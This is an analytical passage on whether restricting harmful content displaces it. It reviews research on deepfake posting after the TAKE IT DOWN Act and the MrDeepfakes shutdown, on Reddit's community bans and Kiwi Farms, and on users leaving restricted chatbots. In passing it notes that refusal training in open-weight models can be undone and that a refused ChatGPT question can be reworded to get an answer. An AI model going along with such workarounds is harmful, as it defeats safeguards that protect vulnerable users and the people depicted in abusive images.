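A similar sequence happened in 2025 with sexual deepfakes, fake explicit images of real people made without their consent. On April 28 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images and required platforms to remove them when notified. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, shut down, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community.

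Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites. These were 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, and two sites they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They collected posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote.

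The researchers used a method called synthetic control because the sites might have been growing anyway, which would have made a simple comparison of posts before and after the vote misleading. For each deepfake section, they found a weighted mix of other pornography sections on the same site whose weekly numbers had followed a similar path before the vote. They used that mix to forecast the deepfake section's weekly numbers without the vote and the shutdown. If the forecast was 1,000 posts for a later week and users made 1,700, the estimated effect for that week would be 700 posts.

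To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise for the other sections, pretending that each of those was the one affected. A rank of 1 in the table means that the real deepfake section departed from its forecast more sharply than any of the others, relative to how well the forecast had fitted before the vote:

| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from forecast | Rank |
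|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | -65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

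Over 23 weeks, the increase on Website A was about 17,000 posts, more than a fifth of everything users posted in that section during the study. The increase on 4chan was about 76,000 posts, or 15% of the section's total. Activity stayed above the forecasts for much of the period, so the increases were not just a brief reaction to the news. The changes in Website B's other two sections were small enough to be due to chance.

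The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads in the 4chan request section. About 86% were requests for a sexual deepfake. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

The study provides good evidence that the new law and the shutdown did not quickly reduce deepfake activity on these sites. It is weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes users moved to them, because the researchers did not track individual users between sites. The size of the increase is also a reason for doubt. Users had made 48,734 posts with media on MrDeepfakes over several years, an average of well under 200 a week, and the increase on Website A alone was more than three times that average. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier toward the end, or its posts may have taken more work to make, but something else probably contributed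 to the increase too.

Better AI tools might explain the increase in deepfake posts. The comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography, so a new image generator that made deepfakes easier to produce would have increased posts in the deepfake sections without affecting the forecasts. Another possible explanation is that Civitai removed all its models of real people on May 22, 2025, less than four weeks after the vote. Someone who could no longer make an image there might have asked a stranger on 4chan to make it. That would also be displacement, but from an AI service rather than MrDeepfakes.

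Activity on Website A began to exceed its forecast in mid-March, before either event and around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the analysis to March 16, they still found an increase, but they could not tell whether users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one. 4chan had only nine usable comparison sections and was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its forecast less reliable. On Website B, users choose their own labels, so some may have stopped tagging pictures as "celebrities" without posting fewer of them.

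The data also end about five months after the vote, so they show how people responded to a law they had heard about, but not how they would respond to years of prosecutions. Results from a longer study could differ in either direction. Shah describes a ban on brothel-based sex work in Indonesia. The market shrank at first but returned to its original size within five years, in a less organized and more hidden form.

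### Smaller communities after Reddit's bans

Studies of hate and harassment communities have found more lasting reductions. Reddit banned five communities in 2015 for breaking its harassment rules. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) summarizes research which found that members who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech afterward, and that they tried and failed to set up replacement communities there.

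In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 communities for promoting hate. Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Ban*, followed nearly 17,000 regular members of the 15 most popular ones and compared what they wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban. About 15.6% stopped posting altogether. Those who remained became 6.6% less toxic on average, as measured by software that scores comments for toxicity, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic.

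The people who left tended to be more toxic than those who stayed, so Reddit became milder partly by losing them. They may have kept posting elsewhere. Some may also have returned to Reddit under new names, and this method would still count them as having left.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them: r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blame their lack of a partner on their looks and on women. Between the 120 days before the move and the 120 days after it, the number of people posting fell from about 80,000 to about 38,500 in the first community and from about 18,000 to about 2,300 in the second. The new sites also attracted fewer newcomers. The Trump supporters became more hostile after moving, while the language of the r/Incels users changed little.

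Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, lost about half its activity after several technology companies cut off services to it in 2022. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) estimates that 87% of its casual users left but only half of its core members did. While the forum was down, some of its activity moved to the messaging app Telegram, but it was back online within weeks.

These results look better than those for deepfakes and sex ads partly because the researchers measured different things. A study of people who stay on Reddit can't measure what those who leave do elsewhere, while the deepfake study looked only at other sites. But the studies that followed communities to new websites still found that many members had not moved there.

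The most likely reason is that a community is harder to replace than a service. Someone who enjoys arguing with thousands of people on Reddit gets less from a small site with a few regulars, and may not bother to move. A sex worker can find clients on a new site, and someone who wants a deepfake can get one there, whether or not their friends move too. If so, people who want a chatbot to write an erotic story should switch easily, because another model can write one. People who are attached to a particular companion should be less likely to switch, since another app can't immediately offer the same character or shared history.

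### What is known about people who leave restricted chatbots

There is much less evidence about chatbots. Some Reddit users discuss switching between companion apps, but neither their posts nor Replika's user figures show how many people moved. Tumblr's traffic estimates were similarly limited because they recorded a fall in visits but not where people went.

Developers and hobbyists train or edit open-weight models to refuse less, and the sites that host these "uncensored" versions publish download counts. These counts measure interest in the models much better than they measure use. One person may download ten versions and use none, while a company may download a single copy and serve a million customers with it. Once a model runs on someone's own computer, its developer usually has no record of what that person asks it.

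Companies that host open-weight models for other people can directly measure how much of their traffic is roleplay, but that wouldn't show why people chose those models. Some want privacy, a lower price or a model that nobody will change, and much roleplay is fantasy adventure that any mainstream chatbot would allow. Roleplay's share of traffic can also rise without any increase in roleplay. Suppose a service handles 10 million roleplay requests and 10 million other requests a week. If programmers then take 5 million of the other requests to a better coding model, roleplay's share rises from 50% to 67%.

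A convincing study would look for a sudden increase in roleplay on other services just after a chatbot company tightened its rules, and compare it with other kinds of traffic on those services. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors would be a good test, because the company announced it in advance with a firm date. If the companies shared weekly totals, researchers could use much the same method that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used for deepfakes, though they would still miss anyone who ran a model at home.

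The 4chan requests are the closest thing to a measurement of people getting AI material that mainstream services refuse to make. They also suggest that counting users of uncensored models would understate their reach. A person who can't operate an image model can ask someone who can, and some threads received dozens of replies with images or other media. One skilled user with a permissive model could supply many people who have never downloaded one. Such sharing probably matters less for text, because almost anyone can use a chatbot.

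Some users stay on the same service and work around its restrictions. Instagram users got around blocked hashtags by changing the spelling, and a ChatGPT user can reword a refused question in seconds. A company that counts only refusals may record a success even when the user got the answer on the second try.

### Whether the alternatives are less safe

The sites in the deepfake study handled removal requests differently. Website A had no formal way to request the removal of an image. Website B generally honored requests, at least after images were posted, and kept a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers who did not want their material there. 4chan accepted requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request, and people may already have saved the images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three was taking deepfakes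 down. But MrDeepfakes was hardly safe either, so users' moving from it to these sites may have made little difference to the people in the pictures.

People who leave a mainstream chatbot can lose more protection than people who leave a social media site. A company that hosts a chatbot can check ages, filter messages, offer crisis contacts and ban someone who makes sexual images of a classmate. A model run on a home computer has none of these controls unless the computer's owner adds them. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but people can undo much of that training in an open-weight model.

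Al Hasan and Biswas found that not all open-weight models are permissive to begin with. But someone who leaves ChatGPT because it refused a request will presumably look for a model that accepts it, so the average open-weight model is a poor guide to the one they will choose.

A different app can also be less safe even if it uses the same model, as Cantor and colleagues' comparison of Claude's website and API suggests.

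How much it matters that users move elsewhere depends on what they wanted. An adult who reads erotica from a model on her own laptop loses few protections she needed and gains privacy. A suicidal teenager who switches to an uncensored model could lose crisis contacts and parental alerts, and may get instructions that ChatGPT would have withheld. Refusing to provide those instructions is still right, because looking for another source takes time and some people will not bother. But a refusal that ends the conversation gives the teenager another reason to look elsewhere.
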